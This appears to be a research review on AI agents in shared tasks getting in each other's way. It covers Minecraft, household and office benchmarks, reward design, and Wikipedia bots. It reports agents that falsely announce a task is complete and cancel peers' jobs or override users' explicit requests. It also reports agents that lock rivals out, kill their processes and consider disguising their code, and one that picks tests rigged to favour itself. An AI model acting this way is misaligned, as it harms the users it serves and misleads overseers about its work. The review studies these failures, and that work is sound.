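Faldor and colleagues' agents had shared notes and a team-wide chat. One agent, janesick, burned to death while carrying twelve units of an ingredient called blaze powder, and one second later reported coming back with it. Another agent, gyldenia, pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. If the report had been made in a private conversation, gyldenia might never have seen it. We can't attribute gyldenia's correction to the chat alone, because these agents also ran on a much newer model and had a different task.

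A message doesn't help if the sender then does something else. In one worked example from White and colleagues' prompts, an agent tells its partner "I can build the base, you can build the walls", but issues a command to build a wall in the same message. A partner that believed the message would also start on the walls. Although the example is about building, White and colleagues list it under cooking, so the construction agents may never have seen it.

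### A wall that is never finished

The command in that example is also ambiguous. It asks for a 10 by 10 wall at a single point, but doesn't specify whether the point is a corner or the middle, or which way the wall should run. Two agents could easily interpret it differently, and a difference of one block is enough to keep them undoing each other's work indefinitely.

In an invented example, two agents have to build a wall five blocks long, starting from a marker at x = 0. The first agent counts the marker's position and thinks the wall runs from x = 0 to 4, while the second starts next to the marker and thinks it runs from x = 1 to 5. Each agent places the blocks that its reading requires and clears any that its reading excludes.

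| Turn | Agent | Removes | Places | Wall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | First | 5 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | Second | 0 | 5 | 1 to 5 |

The four blocks at positions 1 to 4 stay in place, but positions 0 and 5 change on every turn. If a turn takes 30 seconds, the agents will have 20 turns in ten minutes and will spend 19 of them making 38 changes without making progress.

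Each agent sees a gap and a stray block, and repairs them. Neither is hostile or has forgotten anything. A better view of the wall wouldn't help, because the agents would only notice and reverse each other's changes sooner. Changing the order of the steps doesn't help either, because no wall satisfies both agents. In the block puzzle, a tower did satisfy both, and they only had to build it in the right order. Here the agents have to agree on where the wall starts.

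If the team's blueprint shows blocks 0 to 4, the second agent undoes the first agent's work each time it removes block 0, and the first agent corrects a mistake each time it removes block 5. If the team has only the ambiguous instruction, it hasn't decided which of the two end blocks it needs, and the definition of undoing doesn't determine that either.

The loop also requires at least one agent that clears blocks. If both agents only added what was missing, they would end up with a wall six blocks long and stop. If only the first agent cleared blocks, position 0 would stay filled and position 5 would keep changing.

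An agent that copies its coordinates from a MineCollab blueprint shouldn't have this problem. The shift would have to come from somewhere else, such as a program that counts from one instead of zero. White and colleagues don't describe a case like this, but it would be easy to recognise in an action log, because the same two positions would keep changing while the rest of the wall stayed the same.

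## How common is interference in other embodied tasks, and does a larger team make it worse?

Suppose two teams build from the same 100-block blueprint. The first makes 90 correct placements, but its members dig up 30 of those blocks. The second makes 60 correct placements and loses none. Both finish with 60 blocks in place and get the same score.

### The undone share

One way to separate the two teams is to compare what teammates destroyed with what the team achieved along the way:

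undone share = needed blocks removed by teammates ÷ correct placements

The undone share is 30/90, or a third, for the first team and zero for the second. The denominator includes every correct placement, even one that restores a lost block. If a team places 60 correct blocks, teammates undo 40 of them, and the team puts back 16, it has made 76 correct placements and its undone share is 40/76, or about 53%.

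The undone share measures wasted labour, which can be high even when the building looks nearly finished. In the example of the two agents who disagreed about where a five-block wall starts, suppose the blueprint matches the first agent's starting point. Over 20 turns, the first agent makes 14 correct placements, five to build the wall and nine to put block 0 back. The second agent removes block 0 ten times. The undone share is 10 of 14, or 71%, although the other four blocks never moved.

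In household tasks, a researcher would count conditions, such as "the plate is on the table", instead of blocks. The closest recent studies record how often two agents reach for the same object, how many actions achieve nothing, or how long agents wait, but they don't count undoing directly.

### Reaching for the same object

The household benchmark by Liu and colleagues has the most direct measurements of agents getting in each other's way. Its 96 tasks take place in a simulated apartment and include setting the dinner table and putting food in the fridge. Each task has a parallel version, in which any agent can enter any room, and a sequential version, in which each agent can enter only its own rooms, so the agents have to hand objects to each other. By default, the agents start with a list of places where the objects might be, and each can send a message to the whole team before every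 action.

The conflict action rate was low for teams of two. Across four models on the parallel tasks, between 0.8% and 2.0% of actions clashed with a teammate's when the agents could talk, and between 1.7% and 3.6% when they couldn't. A run lasts at most 60 steps, so a rate of 2% means about one clashing action in a full run.

Liu and colleagues also report duplicate grabs, in which two or more agents try to pick up the same object, and these rates look much worse than the conflict action rates. Among open-weight models, InternVL3.5-241B had a rate of 21.9% in teams of two, and Qwen3-32B-VL reached 57.4% in teams of five. The two measures probably have different denominators. The 21.9% figure matches 21 out of 96 tasks, which suggests that it is the share of runs with at least one duplicate grab, whereas the conflict action rate is a share of actions. A team could clash once in every run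 and still have a conflict action rate of only a few percent.

A duplicate grab is interference that doesn't undo any work. When several agents grab the same object at once, the simulator gives it to one of them at random and the others do nothing for that step. The team loses a step, or several if an agent crossed the apartment for the object.

Runs with a grab conflict succeeded 71.4% of the time, nine percentage points lower than runs without one. The conflicts may have caused some of those failures, but the comparison pools all models and team sizes, and a weak model might both have more conflicts and fail more for other reasons.

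An agent in this benchmark could also undo a teammate's work, for example by picking up a cup the teammate had already put on the right table. Liu and colleagues don't measure this. The tasks probably give agents little reason to do it, because a cup on the coffee table isn't raw material for anything else. When setting up a task, the benchmark's software also avoids putting objects on surfaces needed for other goals, so agents have less to clear away. Low conflict rates in these household tasks therefore don't show that agents would leave each other's work intact in construction tasks.

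### From one agent to five

White and colleagues' larger Minecraft teams did worse, but they also tended to have more dishes to make. Liu and colleagues kept the tasks the same and gave every team a total of 60 steps, so a lone agent got 60 and each member of a team of five got 12. The table shows the percentage of parallel tasks that two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model completed, with and without communication.

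| Agents | Steps per agent | 32B, with messages | 32B, without | 8B, with messages | 8B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 2 | 30 | 80.2 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| 4 | 15 | 84.4 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 32.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 74.0 | – | 45.8 | – |

When agents could exchange messages, success rose with team size and then fell. The larger model did best with four agents and the smaller one with three. With both models, five agents still did better than one, with no more steps in total. They also finished within 12 rounds, while a lone agent could take 60, so the team of five would compare better in a real home, where people care how long the job takes, than it does in the table.

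Liu and colleagues partly attribute the drop at five agents to the rise in duplicate grabs. Duplicate grabs can rise even if the agents are no clumsier, because five agents form ten pairs, while two agents form only one. If each pair had an 8% chance of reaching for the same object during a run, independently of the others, about 57% of runs with five agents would contain at least one duplicate grab.

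The way the benchmark divides the steps probably contributes too. Moving an object from one room to another can take six actions: walking to the room, walking to the object, grabbing it, walking to the target room, walking to the right surface and putting the object down. An agent with 12 steps can do that twice, with no steps left to open a cupboard or make up for a failed grab. An agent that runs out of work can't give its remaining steps to a teammate. The larger model's drop from four agents to five is only ten tasks out of 96, so its exact size is uncertain.

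Difficult tasks still benefited from extra agents. On tasks with seven objects, the larger model succeeded 38.5% of the time with one agent, 75.0% with four and 66.7% with five, though there were only about a dozen such tasks.

Without messages, the larger model did no better with two agents than with one, and it did worse with each agent added after that. The smaller model's results were more erratic. Removing messages hurt performance far more on the sequential tasks than on the parallel ones, because the sequential tasks required agents to meet to hand things over. In teams of two, the score of Gemma4-31B, a Google model, fell from 82.3% to 17.7% on the sequential tasks and from 83.3% to 71.9% on the parallel tasks.

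Messages also gave agents a new way to make their teammates fail. In 1% to 1.5% of runs, an agent falsely announced that the task was complete, and none of those runs succeeded. In one example, an agent reported that everything was on the bathroom counter, and the whole team waited until time ran out. In another example, an agent mistook a bowl for a wineglass and put it on the kitchen table, and two teammates then stopped looking for the real wineglass. In both cases, agents left necessary work undone because they believed a teammate had done it, but no finished work was lost.

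### Actions that achieve nothing

Two agents can waste a lot of effort without reaching for the same object. In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) used a broader measure called extraneous effort, which is the share of successful actions that didn't increase the completed fraction of the task. PARTNR is a benchmark from Meta with 100,000 household tasks, in which a simulated robot works with a simulated human. A language model or a real person can control either one.

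Taking a needed plate off the table would count as extraneous effort, but so would moving a lamp unrelated to the task. Putting the plate back might count as useful if it raised the completed fraction again. The measure therefore includes some undoing, but it can't be used to calculate the share of work that agents undid.

Two agents with separate language-model planners expended four times as much extraneous effort as a single agent. They also needed 3,295 simulation steps on average, compared with 2,519 for one agent, though the success rate was 73% in both cases. When one model made the decisions for both bodies and knew the state of both, the average fell to 2,298 steps. This suggests that the second body was useful and that the inefficiency came from dividing decisions and information between two planners. The tests used Llama 3.1 70B, which is now an old model.

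Real people also wasted more effort in pairs. Extraneous effort rose from 9% for one person to 15% for two, but the pairs still finished in 22% fewer steps. People who worked with a robot controlled by a language model had less extraneous effort than the human pairs, at 12% or 13% depending on the model, yet they took longer than people working alone. The robot did only 16% to 26% of the subtasks when a model controlled it, compared with 59% when a second person did. A partner that does little has few chances to interfere, so a low rate of interference isn't always a sign of good teamwork.

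Chang and colleagues mention "undoing completed steps" among the errors that language-model planners made, along with skipping steps and doing them in the wrong order. They don't count these errors separately or say whether agents undid their own steps or their partner's.

PARTNR's evaluation software already does much of what such a count requires. It checks the whole sequence of states in a run against a list of conditions, such as "the toy truck is in the toy box", and marks which of them must hold at the end. If the task is to take a cup to the kitchen, fill it and bring it to the dining table, "the cup is in the kitchen" has to become true at some point but can later become false, while "the cup is on the dining table" has to stay true. This distinction captures much of what it means for a team to still need a condition. However, the score doesn't depend on which agent did what, so a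 lost condition can lower it without showing who was responsible. To calculate an undone share, a researcher would have to record which agent caused each change.

### Seeing what a partner is doing

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* used 1,000 PARTNR tasks to test which information about a partner helps. It lists timing conflicts, race conditions and extraneous actions as the coordination failures of interest. In a race condition, the result depends on which agent acts first, as when two agents go to fetch the same cup and the second finds it gone. The study doesn't count race conditions or timing conflicts separately, so extraneous effort is again the closest measure of interference.

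The two agents couldn't send messages, and at first each saw only what was in its own field of view. The experiments then added two kinds of information, both available only while the agents were in the same room. With the first, an agent could see its partner's visible actions, such as picking up an apple, and the objects in its partner's view. With the second, the agents pooled everything they knew about where objects were, but couldn't tell from this who had moved them. The table gives extraneous effort as a percentage, where lower is better.

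| Model | Neither | Partner's activity | Object locations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4 | 36.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3 | 33.0 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 28.1 | 34.8 | 27.5 |

These percentages don't show how much of the waste came from having a partner, because every run had two agents and an agent working alone could also move the wrong object.

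Seeing the partner's activity reduced wasted effort for all four models. Knowing more about the objects cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, but it increased wasted effort for both Llama models and lowered the smaller one's success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* suggests that the smaller Llama model couldn't connect changes in its list of objects with its partner's actions. This explanation fits the results, since the problem disappeared when the model could also see what its partner was doing. A weak agent on a building site could have the same problem, since a Minecraft agent's list of nearby blocks doesn't show who placed them either.

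The study also had agents predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points, even though wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16. This is probably because agents left jobs for their partner that the partner then didn't do. The study ran each condition only once on the 1,000 tasks, so differences of a point or two are unreliable, but the fall in success was consistent.

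### Other reasons why larger teams do worse

A lower score for a larger team doesn't by itself show that the agents interfered with each other. In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three and six agents in MA-Crafter, a two-dimensional world where agents gather resources and make tools. Some resources require teamwork. For example, to collect iron, three agents with stone pickaxes have to stand next to it and act at the same time.

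When the agents couldn't communicate, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 809 on average with three agents and 691 with six. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to agents competing for the same resources. But each team size had only five runs, with standard deviations of 406 and 304, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The larger team also scored more per step, 9.9 compared with 8.2. Its total was lower because it completed only 68 steps on average, against 100 for the smaller team. Each run had a limit on real time as well as on steps, and the simulated world moved forward only when every agent had a plan, so a larger team was more likely to be waiting for an agent to finish planning. Competition for resources doesn't explain why the total fell, but it may have limited the gain per step, since doubling the team raised that score by only about a fifth.

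Other teams scored higher with more agents. When one agent acted as leader, the average score of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, rose from 39 with three agents to 142 with six.

Yang and colleagues measure how far each attempt falls short of its requirements for position, timing and tools, rather than how often agents undo each other's work. With three GPT-5.4 agents, the average shortfall in position was between 36% and 43%, depending on how the agents communicated. With six, it ranged from 25% to 47%. A large shortfall means that too few agents were in the right place, which is closer to a teammate being absent than to one interfering.

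In their other test world, such a measure can miss undoing entirely. Agents there push blocks towards a goal on the right, and a heavy block needs several agents pushing together. Suppose two agents move a block five squares right and two teammates then push it five squares back. The teammates have undone all the progress, but they have met every requirement because they stood in the right place and pushed at the same time.

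Building a shelter can become harder with more agents even if they never interfere. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 634 tasks for teams of two to eight agents. In some, the team must build a shelter before lava, water or snow arrives. Success tended to fall with team size in these tasks, but it rose when agents had to mine blocks before they vanished or fight a boss monster.

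Yi and colleagues point out that a larger team needs more blocks and a bigger shelter, and that every member has to survive. If each agent had an independent 90% chance of surviving, a team of two would succeed 81% of the time and a team of eight only 43%. A larger team can also gather more blocks, but all its members still have to survive.

Slow planning also accounts for many of the failures. When one agent directed the others, teams using GPT-5.1 succeeded in 42% of the shelter tasks if the game paused during each call to the model, but in only 15% if it kept running. A call typically took around 20 seconds. When the agents planned separately and negotiated with each other, they succeeded in 24% of tasks with pauses and 2% without, because negotiating used up time they needed for building.

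The shelter tasks would be well suited to measuring how often agents undo each other's work, because the agents need building material urgently and can easily take it from a half-finished wall. Yi and colleagues recorded success, messages, computation and the time spent planning, acting and waiting, but not whether agents took blocks from each other's walls.

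## What happens when teammates have different objectives?

Suppose an agent on a building site needs six stones. It can take them from a teammate's wall at one step each, or fetch them from a quarry at three steps each. If it takes them from the wall, the teammate has to rebuild, which takes four steps per stone, three to fetch a new one and one to place it.

| Source of the stones | Agent's steps | Teammate's steps | Team's total |
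|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Quarry | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Taking material from the wall saves the agent 12 steps but makes the team take 12 more. If the agent's only objective is to finish its own part quickly, telling it what the wall is for won't stop it, so it needs a different objective.

The robber can end up worse off too. Suppose the teammate also needs six stones and reasons the same way. Each saves 12 steps by robbing, whatever the other does. But if both rob, each spends 30 steps, six taking stones and 24 rebuilding, compared with 18 if both had gone to the quarry.

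### When a private score matches the team's

A private utility is the number that one agent tries to maximize. In the example, it is minus the agent's own steps, while the team's score, G, is minus the team's total steps. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how a designer can, without modeling the whole system in detail, choose private utilities so that agents pursuing them also raise G. Their examples include satellite constellations and planetary rovers.

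Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a system "factored" when, for every agent, a change in that agent's actions alone raises its private utility if and only if the change, with all its later consequences, raises G. The stone example isn't factored, because switching from the quarry to the wall raises the agent's utility from −18 to −6 but lowers G from −18 to −30.

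Even when the private utilities add up to G, as they do in the stone example, an agent can gain by doing something that hurts its teammate more than it helps the agent. Wolpert and Tumer give a similar case with two routers, machines that choose paths for data. Both can use a shared link, which carries a penalty of 1 if one packet travels on it but 8 if two do. Each also has its own link, with a penalty of 2. Each router prefers the shared link, so their total penalty is 8 instead of 4.

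The simplest factored arrangement gives every agent G as its own utility. But G depends on what every agent does, which makes it hard for an agent to learn from experience. On a site with 50 agents, one agent could save the team 12 steps by going to the quarry and still see G fall because another agent dropped a load of bricks.

### The difference reward

The difference reward keeps the agent's incentive the same as the team's and removes much of that noise:

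D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is the record of what every agent did, and "z without i" is the same record with agent i taken out. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* gives two reasons D_i is useful. Any action that increases D_i also increases G, and D_i is a cleaner signal because it leaves out much of what the other agents did.

The first property holds because agent i's choice doesn't affect the second term. If the agent does something different, only G(z) changes, so D_i changes by exactly as much as G. For this to work, "z without i" has to leave out everything that depends on the agent's choice, including its teammates' reactions. Wolpert and Tumer call these dependent parts the agent's effect set.

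In the stone example, the effect set includes the rebuilding. Without the agent and everything it caused, neither the agent's steps nor the teammate's 24 steps happen, so the second term is zero. (The value of the agent's finished stonework is the same either way and can be ignored.)

- **Wall:** D_i = −30 − 0 = −30
- **Quarry:** D_i = −18 − 0 = −18

The quarry now scores 12 higher than robbing the wall, so the difference reward reverses the agent's choice. A designer could lose this effect by deleting only the agent's own steps. The record without the agent would then still include the teammate's 24 steps of rebuilding, and robbing the wall would score −30 − (−24) = −6. This equals the agent's original private utility, so the agent would rob the wall again.

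Wolpert and Tumer named their version the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. They tested it in simulated data networks, using only a rough estimate of each router's effect set. When routers instead sent data along the lowest-cost path for that data, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher.

### Working out what would have happened

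Calculating a difference reward requires the team's score in a situation that never occurred. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that designers can calculate this score directly in some domains but have to estimate it in others.

One way to measure an agent's contribution is to rerun the simulation without that agent's work. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft to fight a spreading fire. The simulator could return to any moment and replay one step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting. That agent's reward was the amount of extra burning in the replay.

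Teams trained with the difference reward had a burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for teams whose members all received the same reward (lower is better). They also did better in all eight paired runs than teams whose members were each rewarded for treating ground on or beside the fire. That scheme rewarded both agents when two treated the same ground, while the difference reward gave nothing to an agent that exactly duplicated a teammate's treatment.

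This is good evidence that difference rewards discourage duplication, but little evidence that they stop agents from undoing each other's work. Firefighting in this simulator can't make the fire worse, so an agent's reward is never negative. The replay also covers only one step. On a building site, a teammate might not start rebuilding until much later, so a one-step replay would miss the harm of removing a block unless the team's score fell as soon as the block left the wall.

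Many real settings have no simulator that can rewind. The usual substitute is a critic, a model that learns to predict the team's results and estimates each agent's contribution from its predictions. In Moghaddasi's experiments, training with such a critic worked no better than giving everyone the same reward. Four critics predicted the team's results well, with an R² of about 0.9, but their estimates of each action's contribution were 9 to 42 times larger than the contributions measured by replay.

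*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also applies the idea to language models, rewarding each agent according to how the joint result changes when that agent is removed and the others stay fixed.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that rewarding agents for their apparent contributions could encourage them to claim credit they haven't earned, or to hide their work so that others can't claim it. Boasting wouldn't increase an exact difference reward, because it doesn't change what gets built. But if a model estimates contributions from what the agents wrote, an agent might get a higher reward by writing a more impressive account of its work.

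### One agent for each user

A designer can choose the rewards only if one designer is training the whole team. Increasingly, agents belonging to different people work in the same workspace, and nobody controls their objectives. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this with office tasks instead of construction. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, comparing one coordinator that served every user with a team that had a separate agent for each user. The users' requests competed for a limited resource but left room for compromise.

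In 25 of the scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models. In one example, four people had queued jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units in which models process text), but the budget was 100 million. Nadia needed her results for an executive review on Monday. Rosa's job was the largest, but she said it could easily wait until Friday. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the value under the best possible plan.

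| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64 | 32 |
| Team with messages | 30 | 12 |
| Team without messages | 7 | 2 |

Much of the trouble was that agents did too little. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The jobs in the published example started automatically and could use up the budget without finishing if no agent stopped any of them. To get a good result, an agent had to stop jobs that weren't its own.

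A **takeover** occurs when an agent stops a peer's running job without prior agreement or notice. The software let any agent cancel any job, and a cancelled job lost all its progress. GPT and Qwen agents made between 3.9 and 7.1 takeovers per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Opus 5 made none.

Paliskara and colleagues counted only cancellations and cuts to zero workers, and they excluded any action the agent told the owner about afterwards. The figures therefore leave out some cases in which the owner never agreed. Sonnet 5, one of the models being compared, judged whether each owner had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's. The gap between the models is large, but an independent judge would make it more convincing.

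Episodes with takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. This doesn't prove that takeovers raised the scores, because the agents in those episodes may simply have been more active. But takeovers aren't necessarily harmful to the team. Stopping Rosa's job so that Nadia's can finish may increase a difference reward. Even so, a high team score doesn't show that the agents behaved well, since the owner of a cancelled job might have wanted to be consulted.

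Adding a team lead raised the scores at every team size. A lead told to rank jobs by value also beat the coordinator in scenarios with four and eight users. Some of the lead's advantage may have come from clearer instructions, because every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". In a related test, where four users competed to get code changes approved before a deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.

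In a simulated clinic, agents were too reluctant to undo existing work. The calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant cancelling somebody's routine appointment and finding that person another one. Opus 5 teams did both in about 70% of cases, compared with about 84% for the coordinator. Most of the urgent patients they failed were booked for a later day because the agents didn't displace a routine appointment.

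An appointment is a little like a finished wall, in that somebody arranged it and somebody still wants it, but here the right action was to undo it and make a replacement. When agents were instructed, among other things, not to put off urgent patients and to book them before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95%. The coordinator's rate was 84%, but it didn't receive those instructions, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

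### Changing another person's order

The clearest cases of agents spoiling each other's work came from 25 scenarios about group orders and bookings. In one, four colleagues shared a food order with a $92 limit. Darius, who has coeliac disease, had asked the others not to spend the budget on an expensive certified gluten-free meal for him. He wanted two gluten-free side dishes instead, which brought the whole order to $91.90.

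An **override** is an edit to shared work that goes against another user's explicit request, such as removing Darius's potatoes. Replacing his side dishes with the certified meal would also be an override, even if the agent meant to treat him well. At least one override occurred in 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model. One Sonnet 5 episode had 519 overrides, which suggests that agents were repeatedly reversing each other's edits.

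Paliskara and colleagues used a slightly wider definition, so some of these edits came from the requesting user's own agent. When Claude agents edited another user's items in this way, about 97% of the edits came before any message from that user's agent. A house rule against changing other people's items without asking reduced the share of Sonnet 5 episodes with an override from 74% to 58%, but it made no real difference for Opus 5.

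The coordinator satisfied the chosen user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Paliskara and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish that overrides explain this difference. In 45% of the Opus 5 episodes with an override, and 36% of the Sonnet 5 ones, the order matched the request again by the time an agent submitted it. An agent could also get the order wrong without overriding anything, for example by submitting it too soon.

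Unread messages seem to have been a large part of the problem. In 94% to 99% of completed team episodes, someone had sent the request to the agent that submitted the order, but the message had reached that agent's working context in only 47% to 67%. The other messages were being held until the agent finished its turn.

Paliskara and colleagues therefore added a guard that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. They reran episodes that had failed, with the guard and without any change. The table gives the percentage of reruns that satisfied the request.

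| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| Guard against unread messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |

Almost half of the Opus 5 failures went away by chance in the plain reruns, so the guard's effect has to be measured against those reruns. That effect is about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5, which is strong evidence that many failures came from late information, even though the agents worked for different people. The guard acts only at checkout, so it doesn't stop an agent from changing somebody's order before then. In Minecraft, it would have to block the digging command itself, because the floor may already be gone by the time a team declares the building finished.

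### When damage becomes a means

When an agent takes six stones from a wall, the damage is a side effect, because the agent would still have the stones if the wall repaired itself. When an agent cancels a peer's job to save tokens, the damage is a means, because the agent saves tokens only if the job stays cancelled. For a saboteur, the damage is the goal. A closer quarry would stop the first agent from taking stones from the wall, and a bigger token budget would remove the second agent's reason to cancel the job, but neither would stop a saboteur.

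Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an extreme case of agents harming each other as a side effect. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and some wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent made the queue worse for the others, although none had anything to gain from blocking them.

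In another experiment, agents damaged each other's work as a way to reach their own goals. Three copies of the same model had four hours to rewrite the backend of the same service. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could be running at the end, so their goals were incompatible even though each instruction was ordinary.

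All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' processes. One considered disguising its own version as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone. The agents had misread each other's motives, as two builders might if each kept "repairing" the same wall to a different plan.

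Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by outcome: one agent won by force, locking the others out; all but one gave up; the agents agreed a truce; or the conflict never settled. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

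This is encouraging, but how a run ended doesn't show how much damage the agents did first. In some Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked out the others and then restored their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner.

A difference reward wouldn't have helped these agents, because it is calculated from a shared team objective, G, and their instructions didn't supply one. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents made up a substitute by holding a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other agents gave up their assignments. That ended the conflict, but the users who had asked for the other languages had no part in the decision.

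The experiment made conflict very likely because it gave the agents goals that couldn't all be met and the power to lock each other out. It didn't measure how often such conflict occurs in ordinary use, although Anthropic says a behaviour seen in real deployments inspired it. Anderson argues that as training gives agents a stronger drive to finish their tasks, increasingly subtle mistakes could cause surprising conflict, even in teams meant to cooperate.

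### A teammate that says one thing and does another

A saboteur on a team has a reason to sound cooperative. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested whether language-model agents could cope with such a teammate in a version of the video game Overcooked. Four agents had three minutes to chop vegetables, cook soup and serve it, and they could talk while they worked. In most of the 720 episodes, one agent, always Player 2, had hidden instructions to behave in one of three ways:

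- **The Reneger** agreed to do a job and then did a different one.
- **The Misallocator** did useful work that belonged to its teammates.
- **The Disruptor** left half-prepared food on tables far from where the team needed it.

Each of these agents misbehaved in roughly 30% of the relevant actions. The Disruptor came closest to causing damage for its own sake, since it gained nothing by moving the food away. But it mostly obstructed its teammates, because moving an ingredient such as a chopped tomato to a distant table didn't undo the work already done on it.

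The table shows the average number of soups, how many of the 250 allowed actions passed before a teammate first mentioned a problem, and how often teammates named Player 2. The last column gives the percentage of episodes in which someone named Player 2 and described the problem in the same message.

| Player 2 | Soups | First mention | Named (%) | Named with problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 7.4 | – | – | – |
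| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90 | 61 |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88 | 54 |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97 | 31 |

Teams named the Disruptor most often but recovered from it least. They tended to repeat requests, such as asking Player 2 to bring the tomato, without working out that the tomato was on the wrong table. With the Reneger, a teammate could compare Player 2's latest promise with its next action. In almost half of the corrections in those episodes, the speaker took over the job. That was sensible, because Heo and colleagues had set up Player 2 so that chat messages could not change its actions.

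Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the teammate and describing the problem in the same message. Their results also fit a simpler explanation. Some kinds of misbehaviour are easier to understand, and a team that understands the problem can both describe it and work around it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give teams the same diagnosis either in one message or split across two.

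Teams can also blame the wrong agent. In a follow-up with only five episodes per map for each position, Heo and colleagues moved the Disruptor to jobs at the end of the process, such as cooking and serving. Teammates then took 118 to 138 actions to name it, compared with 72 to 77 when it delivered ingredients. Heo and colleagues attribute the delay to the team first suspecting the agents that supplied the food. A builder could easily make the same mistake about who had weakened a wall.

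When agents were told to identify who was causing a breakdown and correct that agent directly, teams with a Disruptor improved from 2.7 soups to 4.8, but fully cooperative teams fell from 8.0 to 5.0 because agents interrupted each other over ordinary delays. Given a gain of 2.1 soups and a loss of 3.0, the instructions raise the average only if more than about 59% of teams contain a Disruptor.

Suspicion may have helped even less than that. In the comparison of instructions, teams with a Disruptor and the ordinary instructions averaged 2.7 soups, but Heo and colleagues report an average of 4.7 elsewhere for what seems to be the same condition. The comparison used 30 pairs of episodes, so the two averages may come from different sets of runs. If 4.7 is more accurate, the stricter instructions hardly helped against the Disruptor.

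## Do software agents that share files or pages undo each other's work too?

Software agents that share pages do undo each other's work, and the longest public record of this comes from Wikipedia. Bots, which are programs that volunteers write to fix links, remove vandalism or add notices, do much of the site's routine editing. Each page has a public history that shows every edit, when it was made and which account made it, so researchers can see when one bot undid another's edit. Nobody has published a similar record for a team of Minecraft builders.

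### Wikipedia's bots

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, tracked 1,549 bots across 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. They counted reverts, which are edits that undo later changes by restoring an earlier version of a page. The table gives their figures for six editions. The percentages show how many of the bots' edits reverted another bot and how many of people's edits reverted another person.

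| Edition | Reverts per bot | Share of bots' edits | Reverts per person | Share of people's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 0.2% | 3.1 | 7.9% |
| Japanese | 100 | 0.6% | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| French | 59 | 0.4% | 2.6 | 4.5% |
| German | 24 | 0.4% | 2.2 | 6.9% |
| Portuguese | 185 | 0.6% | 2.3 | 6.6% |
| Arabic | 162 | 1.1% | 2.2 | 4.4% |

Each bot had far more reverts than each person because bots made far more edits. Per edit, bots reverted each other much less often than people did. Differences in activity also explain most of the gap between the Portuguese and German bots.

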